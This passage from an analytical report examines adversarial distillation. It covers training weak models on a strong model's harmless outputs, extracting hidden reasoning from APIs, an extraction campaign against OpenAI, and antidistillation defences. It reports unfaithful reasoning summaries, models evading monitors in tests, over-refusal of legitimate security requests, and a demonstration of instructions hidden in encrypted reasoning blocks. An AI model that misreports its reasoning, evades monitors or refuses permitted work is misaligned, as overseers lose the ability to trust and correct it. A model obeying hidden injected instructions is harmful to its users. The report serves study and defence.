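The textbooks are a weaker comparison than they sound, though, because they run from high-school to undergraduate level. The result shows that Claude's answers taught more than introductory textbooks did, but not that they taught more than anything else an outsider could obtain, which is the comparison that Brammer's counterfactual possession requires. A stronger open-weight model would be a tougher comparison, and Lambert says such models are now good enough to use as teachers.

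The researchers then changed the training material but kept Llama 3.3 70B as the student. All percentages below are relative to the gap between the untrained student and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training material | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers, closest field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| Harmless answers, neighbouring topics in the same branch of chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.6% |
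| Harmless answers, biology | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.9% |
| Harmless answers, another branch of chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.2% |
| Harmless answers, closest field | Claude Opus 4 | 71.1% |

The 33.7% differs from the main result of 38.8% because the researchers used a different set of harmless questions.

The strength of the teacher made a large difference. The same student models did better with each new teacher released by Anthropic and by OpenAI. Llama gained more from harmless answers by Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, than from harmful answers by the older Claude. The two question sets differed, but the choice of harmless set changed the older teacher's result by only about five points, much less than the 20-point difference here.

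The 71.1% figure is the share of the gap to the older model that the student recovered, not the gap to its teacher. In the invented example, a student that reached 3.4 would have recovered 70% of the gap to a strong model scoring 4.0, but only 47% of the gap to a new teacher scoring 5.0. One task, on which the student's PGR was about 180%, may also have raised the average considerably. If all eight tasks counted equally, the other seven would average about 56%.

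Training on more answers also helped. On some tasks the gains stopped early, while on others they continued up to the largest set the researchers tried. Even that set was far smaller than the 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's February account. A person who wants one skill may therefore generate much less traffic than a company that wants to copy a general-purpose model, so developers cannot rely on traffic volume alone to detect that person.

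### Learning chemistry or learning how to answer

A student might score better because it has learned to write like Claude. To guard against this, the researchers kept answer lengths similar. Training on answers about distant subjects also raised the student's score much less than training on answers from the closest field, even though the answers had much the same length and layout, so style cannot account for the whole gain. It may account for some of it, since training on another branch of chemistry still recovered 11.2%.

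There is also a little evidence about whether the student learned new facts. For four tasks, the researchers checked whether its answers followed a valid overall route to the end product. After training on harmless material, the share of answers with a valid route rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. Each figure comes from only 40 answers, so the rise amounts to about four answers. In a separate test, the trained student generally made equal or better use of a correct route when the researchers supplied one. This looks more like a broad improvement in handling chemistry than a steady gain in forbidden facts.

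### How far to trust the grades

Everything above depends on the score m, and grading such answers is difficult because one wrong detail can ruin a long procedure. Earlier work used keyword rubrics, which count how many expected technical terms an answer contains. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead used what they call an anchored comparison, in which a language model compares each answer with reference answers, one part of the task at a time. The model scores each part on a scale where 4 out of 8 means equal quality.

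The researchers compared both methods with the judgments of chemical weapons experts on 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. They also inserted realistic mistakes into good answers to see which method would detect them.

| Check | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric | Preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on the better answer | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with strength of experts' preference | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
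| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% | Not applicable |

Keyword rubrics agreed with the experts only three percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer, a difference of about four pairs out of 120. They were also worse than that rule at tracking how strongly the experts felt. The choice of method affects the main result. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap by keyword count, but the lower figure of 38.8% is preferable.

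The better method still missed about half the planted mistakes. A student probably makes more subtle errors than the model it imitates, so a grader that misses them would overstate the student's progress. The 88% agreement also may not apply to the main experiment, because the grader compared two answers directly in that test but compared each answer with the references in the main experiment.

The experts checked only the four tasks about making a hazardous substance, where the students' gains were mostly smallest. Much of the average improvement therefore comes from tasks on which nobody compared the grader with an expert, and the average probably overstates progress on making the substance, which is the most important step.

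### Written answers, eight tasks and older models

The experiment measures written instructions that nobody tried to carry out, so it cannot show how much they would help a person who also needs materials, equipment and practical experience. Larger studies have the same limitation. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and 67 experts judged them. The paper calls the artificiality of such exercises irreducible, because researchers cannot let anyone carry out the plans.

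Eight tasks in one area of chemistry are also limited evidence for a claim about restricted skills in general. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to biology, which they describe as more dependent on knowledge. A student model can learn a method from examples, but it may be unable to infer a specific fact that the examples don't contain.

The four student models and the main teacher model date from 2024. If the trend across releases has continued, newer teachers should improve students more. Newer open-weight students already perform better before training, so they may have less to gain.

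### Later results

No direct replication appears to have been published. The nearest contrary result comes from *Fool's Gold* (2026), which tests a defence for open-weight models. The defence makes a model give dangerously wrong values in its hazardous answers if someone strips out its safety training. The paper also tests whether further training on correct, harmless examples repairs those answers. After the same training, a 14-billion-parameter control model without the defence made 7 successful reconstructions out of 24 on a hazardous test, down from 18.

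The two findings can both be right. Kaunismaa and colleagues also saw some students get worse after training on textbooks or on their own answers. Harmless training evidently doesn't improve hazardous skills automatically. The source of the answers and their closeness to the target field matter a great deal. But *Fool's Gold* covers only one model and one family of training recipes, so it is weak evidence about how often the improvement would occur.

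OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* extends the concern to cyber security, warning that a student model trained on many harmless coding and defensive answers may learn skills that also help an attacker. This shows that a second developer takes the risk seriously, but the paper does not provide another measurement of it.

### What filtering single answers can do

In this experiment, the student trained on thousands of answers that would not help anyone do harm, and it still improved at the harmful tasks. A safeguard that checks each answer for harmfulness would have let the whole training set through, even if it were perfectly accurate.

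Keeping harmful answers out of the training set still cut the transfer by about a third, from 50.9% of the gap to 33.7%. This probably understates the benefit, because without any safeguard people wouldn't need to train a student. They could ask the strong model the dangerous question directly and get its full performance, which is 100% of the gap. Against that baseline, a safeguard that forces them to rely on harmless answers removes roughly 60% of the advantage over the weak model.

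However, this protection weakens as teacher models improve. If a new model's harmless answers teach more of a hazardous skill than its predecessor's harmful answers did, the new model can pass on more of that skill even when the filters on both are equally good. The gain from each successful attempt then rises even if the safeguard and the extractor's ingenuity stay the same. This counts against the idea that developers can reduce extraction by supplying ordinary outputs more freely, at least in fields where ordinary outputs teach a restricted skill.

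Stricter filtering did not reduce the recovery of the refused skill. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a demonstration system whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions, blocking almost an entire area of legitimate chemistry, so they could not collect that training set. But it answered enough harmless questions of another kind, and a student trained on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on answers from a comparable unguarded model.

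*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) reports slightly more favourable results from a related biology experiment, in which one model consults another while working on a task. Gains tended to be lower at the stages where classifiers blocked more requests.

Unsafe habits can also pass through a filter. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained students on filtered data from teachers with unsafe habits, such as taking destructive actions. The students' unsafe behaviour still rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points above a control group's in another, though results varied widely between training runs. These results concern a tendency to act badly rather than an ability, and the mechanism may be quite different. They still support the narrower point that inspecting examples one at a time can miss what a student will learn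 from all of them together.

### Possible replies and their costs

Developers could restrict whole fields instead of individual answers. They would not have to restrict all of science, because the student model learned little from distant subjects, and Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat promising. But the closest field is ordinary chemistry, which students, teachers and industrial researchers use every day, so restricting it would block legitimate questions. The demonstration system already refused about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as well as some very basic and safe ones, and its remaining answers were still enough for training.

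Cyber security offers a better measure of how over-refusal affects real users. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes 2,390 interactions from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. The rate reached 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them). Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing words associated with attacks. Restrictions on a branch of science could block legitimate users in much the same way, since they share a vocabulary with illegitimate users.

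Verifying users would let a developer keep a field open to people with a good reason to work in it. This suits the problem better than filtering, because the answers are harmless even when the purpose of collecting them is not. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest verification but concede that it would be imperfect. A developer cannot tell from a genuine credential what its owner will do with the answers, and the fraudulent accounts described by Anthropic often exploited educational and security research programmes, the kind of access that verification is meant to protect. The burden would fall most heavily on independent researchers, students and scientists in countries that the developer does not serve.

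Developers of open-weight models could test before release how much a model improves when trained on a stronger model's answers. The test would have to allow for better teacher models that appear later, since developers can't recall released weights. Kaunismaa and colleagues also raise the possibility of removing hazardous knowledge from open-weight models or implanting false facts in them. *Fool's Gold* gives an early indication of how well implanted false facts might hold up. After the longer of two rounds of harmless training, the defended model still gave fatally wrong hazardous answers about twice as often as an undefended model without that training. But the gap between it and an undefended model with the same training had shrunk from 63 percentage points to about 8, so more training might wear the defence away.

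## Attempts to extract hidden reasoning

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained their student models on text that any customer could read. Distillers also want the hidden reasoning, which customers cannot read.

OpenAI began withholding reasoning text in September 2024 with o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It cited its competitive position, user experience and safety. Reasoning can reveal that a model is planning to deceive someone or break a rule, so OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor it. Training the model to keep its reasoning presentable might have taught it to leave out what a monitor needs to see. OpenAI therefore preferred not to train the reasoning this way, which meant it could contain things the company did not want to show the public. Users saw a summary written by a model instead.

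Anthropic and Google have since stopped returning readable reasoning through their APIs too, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), partly because they fear distillation. Reasoning can also reveal how a model decides what to refuse, and it can include private details from a user's files that don't appear in the answer.

### Encrypted reasoning and preserved thinking

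Besides a summary, many models return their full reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. Developers return this text, even though they want to hide it, because the model may need it later. For example, a model repairing a large program may work out a plan on its first turn and need it twenty turns later. Some models drop their earlier reasoning, but others, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, keep it available on later turns, which is called preserved thinking.

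The developer could store this reasoning on its own servers, but that takes space and makes the API more complicated. Encryption lets the customer store it without being able to read it. The block also includes a code that no longer matches the contents if anyone alters them, so the developer can reject altered reasoning.

Encryption protects the block only while it is outside the developer's systems. Once the customer sends it back, a model has to read the contents to continue from them, and it could repeat them in its reply. Panfilov and colleagues therefore regard encrypted reasoning as "semi-hidden" at best, however good the encryption is. Keeping the reasoning on the developer's servers would prevent people from reusing copied blocks, but the model would still have to be trained not to repeat the reasoning.

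### The value of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can teach a student model more than an answer alone because it shows the teacher model's steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, lists the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation, its term for distillation that developers have not authorised. This ranking reflects developers' concerns and does not measure their losses.

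Even an imitation of a model's hidden reasoning can be useful for training another model. Panfilov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which another team sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini, then trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning from the visible answers and summaries. Without seeing any of GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning, a small open-weight student scored 76.0% on a mathematics test after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone.

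The 7.6-point gain supports the view that detailed reasoning is good training material. It also makes the genuine text somewhat less valuable to an extractor, who can get part of the benefit from an invented substitute. The genuine text's value depends on how much it improves on the best substitute.

### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an organised effort to obtain its models' protected reasoning. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users.

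That is only about four requests per user over two days. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign against Claude, by comparison, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day. Few of the OpenAI accounts would have stood out by volume, but the wording of their prompts connected them.

OpenAI also linked similar prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted this activity by 28 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by then, which suggests the campaign nearly quadrupled in three days. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* instead attributes the larger figure to further investigation. If so, many of the 15,000 may have been active earlier, before OpenAI connected them.

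All these figures count attempts. OpenAI said the requests were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It also didn't say which models the operators had targeted. The published figures are compatible with every request on the two busiest days producing a complete trace, which would have given the operators 16,000 traces, more than the number of prompts in the GPT-5.4 mini experiment. They are also compatible with nearly all the requests failing and the operators gaining almost nothing.

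OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but it does not know whether one actor was behind all the activity. It did not say how many of the users belonged to that cluster. Association with Moonshot also does not mean that these individuals acted on the company's orders. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more, citing security.

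Moonshot had denied in July that it created Kimi K3 through distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought then that nobody could yet judge whether Moonshot had trained on his company's models. Anthropic gave the accusation some support in September, when it reported that Moonshot had saved encrypted reasoning from Claude and later got Claude to turn it back into readable text. Similar reports from two developers are better evidence than a report from one, although both compete with Moonshot and developers share information about such campaigns.

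OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts and tightened its controls on new accounts. It also closed a route that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents, and added checks that withhold replies that appear to expose hidden reasoning. When OpenAI published its report, it had not yet extended these protections to versions of its models hosted by partner companies.

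### What outside researchers recovered

Panfilov and colleagues found that in early July 2026, an ordinary API customer could recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including reasoning from other people's sessions. They estimated that recovering 10,000 long traces would cost about $720 at standard prices, which even a small laboratory could afford.

The researchers had no original text to compare with what they recovered, so they checked its length against the number of reasoning tokens that developers report and charge for. On 120 programming problems, the two closely matched for most inputs. A model inventing plausible reasoning would be unlikely to match the length so consistently, but a matching length does not confirm that every word is right. Some of the recovered text contained private data, which is stronger evidence that it was genuine.

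That data came from session logs posted online. Developers who program with AI agents often share these logs, which can include the encrypted blocks. The researchers collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and AI models, and recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning. A language model then searched the text for private information. It flagged 0.3% of the pieces, but 4.9% of the sessions contained at least one real sensitive item.

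Many of the names and addresses belonged to fictional people in test scenarios, but sessions from real users still yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses. Of the 704 private items in those sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have remained in the encrypted block after the user removed them from the readable text.

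When a user asked an agent to remove sensitive information from a log, the model sometimes listed the passwords or keys in its hidden reasoning as it worked out what to delete. The user could then publish a log that looked clean but still contained them in an encrypted block. Since users cannot read these blocks, the only safe course is to delete them before sharing the log.

The hidden text could also contain harmful material that a safeguard had kept out of the answer. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car manufacturers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its reasoning described how thieves exploit particular weaknesses. Those weaknesses were already well known, so the demonstration gave nobody a new capability, but it showed that a filter can approve an answer even when the reasoning behind it contains what the filter was meant to stop. This happens partly because, under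 the policy that began with o1, developers train models to keep harmful details out of answers but are reluctant to train the reasoning in the same way.

The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide malicious instructions in an encrypted block. A model that resumed a shared session could then follow those instructions, which neither the user nor a monitor reading the visible conversation could see.

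### Traces as evidence of copying

Panfilov and colleagues also used the recovered text to look for signs of distillation, comparing Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning traces with those of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. In an exploratory test, they started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude's and let the model continue. Its reasoning and visible answer both shifted towards Claude's style, and in some cases the answer was almost identical to Claude's. On a physics problem, for example, Kimi K3 used Claude's section heading and nearly the same opening sentences, which it had not done without the fragment.

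This is what one would expect if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, but other explanations are possible. All language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, and a fragment of reasoning about a physics problem also narrows the range of sensible answers. The shift is evidence of such training only to the extent that it exceeds the shift in models not trained on Claude's text. Such models may be hard to find, because people have posted a lot of Claude's writing online and any developer that collects web pages will have gathered some of it.

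Even a strong match would not show whether Moonshot had used Claude's visible answers or its reasoning. The two share many habits of phrasing, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting both.

### Disclosure and repair

Matthew Green, who writes about cryptography, warned in May 2026 that customers could reuse encrypted reasoning outside the conversation that produced it. According to Green, the developers did not acknowledge that this had security implications. The campaign against OpenAI began about a month later.

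Panfilov and colleagues, who built on Green's work, told the affected developers, Microsoft and Hugging Face about their findings before publishing. The developers acknowledged the report, and by August the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses that outside researchers had reported to it.

The operators may have learned of the flaw from Green's public post, in which case openness about it helped them before it helped the defenders. Or they may have found it themselves, as Carlini and colleagues argue can happen with any flaw that researchers keep quiet about. The first known activity came after the post, but this is weak evidence that the operators learned from it, since a campaign of this size takes time to prepare and OpenAI may have missed earlier attempts. Either way, the developers could have limited the damage by acting on the warning in May.

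### Exact reasoning compared with visible output

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI reported an internal study of how much hidden reasoning adds when a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools, which users normally see. Another also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. The training material came from programming and defensive cyber security, and OpenAI wanted to know whether exact reasoning would transfer more of the skills that are also useful in an attack.

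After the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better on the cyber security tests. The researchers then trained both students with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on exact reasoning now led only at the largest inference budget tested, meaning the most computation a model could use on each problem. With less computation, the student trained only on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets" but omits the reversal at lower ones.

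There are two possible explanations, neither of them established. Long traces may teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if the student has room to finish. Reinforcement learning may also let a student develop its own way of reasoning, so that the teacher's matters less.

OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of skills for cyberattacks. The result partly supports this, because exact reasoning still helped at the largest budget, which a serious attacker would probably pay for. But the advantage was smaller after the second stage of training, which capable laboratories routinely carry out, so the result after supervised fine-tuning probably overstates the value of the hidden text to them.

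The study compares two students that both learned from the teacher, but a developer deciding what to show also needs to know how much a student gains from the visible output. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) measured this gain for agentic tasks and found that it was large. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, without any of the teacher's full reasoning and tested it on AppWorld, where a model carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps.

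| What Qwen3-4B learned from | Teacher | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | None | 7% |
| Actions only | Qwen3.6-27B | 18% |
| Actions and short reasoning summaries | Qwen3.6-27B | 35% |
| Visible outputs and the API's reasoning summaries | GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% |

The student trained on outputs from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, also improved from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Students trained on actions alone still reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher, so they had gained the skill without a copy of the reasoning that produced those actions.

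With Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, actions alone raised the score by 11 percentage points, and summaries added another 17. This is consistent with the finding by Allouah and colleagues that summaries still help a student. The usual compromise of hiding the full text but returning a summary may therefore give a distiller a good part of what they want. Anthropic's decision to return no reasoning text by default on many models makes sense given this risk.

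The two studies are compatible. Kopiczko and colleagues could not train a student on GPT-5.6 Luna's exact reasoning, which might have produced a result well above their 48%. Their tests also cover ordinary office and programming work, where a student can learn from seeing which actions succeed. Exact reasoning may matter more when the teacher's visible actions reveal little about how it chose them, which could well be the case when finding an unknown security flaw.

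### How well the new protections work

OpenAI introduced stronger protections in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released on 17 November. It trained the models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining their answers to users who have legitimate reasons for asking. Some classifiers check incoming requests, and others check replies and the data that a model passes to outside tools. The new models also tie reasoning to the conversation history that produced it. If somebody rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, OKDIARIO reports.

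To test these protections, OpenAI used six attacking models that adapted their attempts to the system's responses.

| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These average success rates come from OpenAI's own tests, and no outside group has published a check of them. If real attackers did as well as the test models, 16,000 attempts to recover earlier reasoning would have produced about 8,600 successes under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. A distiller could make up some of the difference by sending more requests, but getting the same number of traces would take 270 times as many, which would make the distiller much easier to notice.

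Real attackers may do better than the average because they can concentrate on whichever method works best, and they may find one that OpenAI did not test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after it had shut down the July campaign and after Panfilov and colleagues found that their attacks no longer worked. Under the old safeguards, adaptive attackers still recovered the model's earlier reasoning more than half the time, so fixing the known routes had evidently left others open.

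More people also appear to be trying to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI says that each week it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, and that the pace increased markedly over the summer. As with Anthropic's counts, some of this increase may reflect better detection. Developers had already stopped showing full reasoning by then, so hiding it did not remove the demand.

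Better protection of hidden reasoning may also lead distillers to collect more visible output. The defence figures measure how often an attacker obtains the reasoning, not how much a student model learns, and the AppWorld results suggest that visible output alone still gives a distiller plenty of useful training data.

### What users and outside researchers lose

A user who cannot see a model's reasoning has to rely on a summary of it, which may be misleading about how the model reached its answer. Panfilov and colleagues compared the summary with the recovered reasoning for a competition geometry problem that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved. The summary describes a step-by-step derivation from the lengths of the sides. In the recovered reasoning, Claude first identifies the problem as a known competition question and states the correct answer before working anything out. Somebody who read only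 the summary would take the solution as evidence of mathematical skill, when Claude may have remembered the answer.

The researchers came across many unfaithful summaries without looking for them, but this is not an estimate of how common they are. They also found reasoning from GPT models that was partly illegible, with broken grammar and repeated words, which a fluent summary would also hide from users. Illegibility matters for safety because a monitor can only check reasoning it can understand.

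Developers can still read the original text, and OpenAI treats the ability to monitor reasoning as a core research goal. OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers instructed them to. It also reports no evidence that the models were concealing their reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. These disclosures are useful, but people outside the company cannot examine Astra's hidden reasoning in everyday use to see whether the same problems arise there.

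Panfilov and colleagues could check Claude's summaries only because they had found a way to recover the original reasoning. When the developers blocked that method, they protected users' passwords and made distillation harder, but they also ended one of the few outside checks on the summaries' accuracy. A developer could restore that check by giving selected researchers access to the original reasoning, much as it might give approved users access to a restricted capability.

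Commercial motives aside, Panfilov and colleagues think that showing users the full reasoning would be better for safety, because many more people could look for signs of trouble. They acknowledge that hidden reasoning lets a model usefully consider harmful information without passing it on. In 2024, OpenAI was also concerned that if the public could read everything a model wrote, its developer would be under pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable. Outsiders might then learn little from reading it.

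As a compromise, the researchers suggest that developers consider showing a model's full reasoning once it is no longer at the frontier. This would give away less to distillers, who would rather copy the newest models, and Kaunismaa and colleagues found that newer teachers improve students more. Outsiders could then study how often summaries misrepresent the older models' reasoning, but they still could not do so for the newest models, whose capabilities developers have the most reason to restrict.

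## Changing outputs so that they are less useful for training

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps it from honest readers as well as distillers. Some researchers have instead tried showing the reasoning with altered wording, so that a person can still follow it but a student model trained on it learns little or even gets worse. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They note that the threat of distillation gives developers a reason to hide token probabilities and summarise reasoning. A defence built into the text would weaken that reason.

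It might be possible to make an output less useful for training without changing what it means to a reader. Training adjusts a student's weights to make each of the teacher's tokens more probable, so two sentences with the same meaning can change those weights differently.

### How antidistillation sampling chooses tokens

Savani and colleagues adjust the teacher model's token probabilities to favour tokens that would impair a student model trained on them. They cannot know which student model a distiller will use, so they estimate the harm on a proxy model.

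Let θ_P be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ_P) its loss on some benchmark, a number that rises as the proxy gets worse. One small training step on a token xₜ₊₁ would change the weights to

θ_P⁺ = θ_P + η ∇log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ_P),

where η is the size of the step and ∇ gives the direction that makes the token more probable fastest. The harm from that token is

Δ = ℓ(θ_P⁺) − ℓ(θ_P).

If Δ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse. But calculating Δ this way would take a training step and a full benchmark run for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher generates a token.

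The researchers found a much cheaper approximation. For very small steps, Δ/η equals the inner product of two directions, the one that raises the loss and the one that makes the token more probable. An inner product is the same whichever direction comes first. So they can move the proxy once in the direction that raises its loss, g = ∇ℓ(θ_P), and see which tokens become more probable:

Δ̂(x) = [log p(x | x₁, …, xₜ; θ_P + εg) − log p(x | x₁, …, xₜ; θ_P)] / ε.

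Here ε is a small number, 0.0001 in their experiments. In practice, the developer keeps two copies of the proxy, one of them slightly damaged. A token gets a high score if the damaged copy gives it a higher probability than the intact copy does. The teacher, with weights θ_T, then draws its next token from

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1/Z) exp[(1/τ) log p(· | x₁, …, xₜ; θ_T) + λΔ̂(·)].

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ controls how much the harm score counts, and at λ = 0 the teacher generates text as usual.

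An invented example with three candidate tokens and τ = 1 shows what λ does.

| Candidate | Usual probability | λΔ̂ | New probability | With λ ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "therefore" | 60% | −0.5 | 36% | Below 0.01% |
| "so" | 39.9% | +0.5 | 64% | 73% |
| "lamp" | 0.1% | +1.0 | 0.3% | 27% |

At the lower strength, the teacher mostly swaps one suitable word for another. At the higher strength, it writes "lamp" more than a quarter of the time, although the word makes no sense there.

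### The price in accuracy and readability

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, on the GSM8K and MATH problems. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes text less useful for training. To push the student below its score before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still got 70% right. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so a developer may not need to guess exactly which student a distiller will train.

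Accuracy measures only final answers, though, and the published samples suggest that the reasoning gets worse by more than accuracy does. When the teacher's accuracy is 82.0%, a sample trace reads almost normally, apart from slips such as 1000 for 100. At 70.8%, close to the headline result, a trace about a painter's sales opens with a string of unrelated words and an apology that the model isn't designed to help with sales calculations, then works out the correct answer. At 28.4%, much of the text is gibberish. These are single examples, but few customers would pay for output like the trace at 70.8%.

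*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), one of the newest proposals, also argues that researchers should judge a defence by how fluent and usable the reasoning is, as well as by the teacher's accuracy. A defence that just makes the teacher write badly will harm the student too, so harm to the student is not enough to show that a defence is good.

The extra computation is a smaller concern. Each token requires two extra passes through the proxy, which nearly doubles the arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The same proxy would add proportionally little to the computation of a far larger commercial model, but it's unclear whether it could predict harm to a much larger student.

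### What remains after reinforcement learning

Savani and colleagues measured their student immediately after fine-tuning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning changes the result. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student, both Qwen models.

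| Strength | Relative fall in teacher's accuracy | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as with unaltered text |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as with unaltered text |
| High | 86% | Still worse |

A 10% relative fall would take a teacher from solving 80% of problems to solving 72%. Javaheri and colleagues think even that would probably be too much for a commercial product. At the low and mild strengths, the students also outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning and no distillation, so the altered text still helped them. The high strength worked only because it made the teacher very bad.

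The likely explanation is that the two stages of training have different effects. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. They measure the first effect with pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If a student has a 5% chance on each independent attempt, its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Reinforcement learning then has some correct answers to strengthen, even though the student usually fails on a single attempt. A defence that lowers a student's accuracy but leaves it able to solve the harder problems occasionally may therefore achieve little once the student has gone through reinforcement learning.

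The experiment used only very small models and mathematics, and nobody has shown that the result holds at the scale of Kimi or Qwen's largest models. But it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning reduced the advantage of training on exact reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a distillation defence after reinforcement learning, and they include Anthropic's evaluation in its August 2026 risk report in that criticism.

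Mathematics is also the wrong subject for judging whether altered text could protect a restricted capability. Savani and colleagues point out that ℓ can measure almost any skill a developer chooses. In principle, a developer could base ℓ on the hazardous chemistry tasks that Kaunismaa and colleagues used, so that training on harmless chemistry answers would teach a model less about how to do those tasks. That would be more valuable than protecting school arithmetic, but none of these experiments tested it.

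### Rewriting the reasoning before showing it

Another approach changes the teacher's reasoning after it has finished answering, so the final answer can stay correct however much the reasoning changes. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that students trained on rewritten reasoning traces scored about 10%, close to random guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. The researchers prompted each model for a final answer after its reasoning, so the drop is unlikely to come only from students failing to give one.

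The amount of rewriting seems to matter. A version that replaced only 30 tokens in each trace had a limited effect, and the researchers suspect that 30 was too few. Another of their methods changed more than 100 tokens on average in the GSM8K experiments.

The size of the effect on MMLU-Pro is also a weakness, because a laboratory whose student model suddenly scores at chance will notice and probably throw the data away. The defence still wastes the distiller's time and money, but it won't damage a finished model unnoticed. A gentler defence is harder to notice, but the results for antidistillation sampling suggest that later training may repair the damage.

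*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) introduces PART, a method that restates a model's reasoning to make it less useful for training while trying to keep the information a reader needs. The restating does not affect the teacher model's ability to answer correctly. The paper reports that PART worked on student models with up to 32 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the student in the original antidistillation experiment but still small compared with the leading commercial models.

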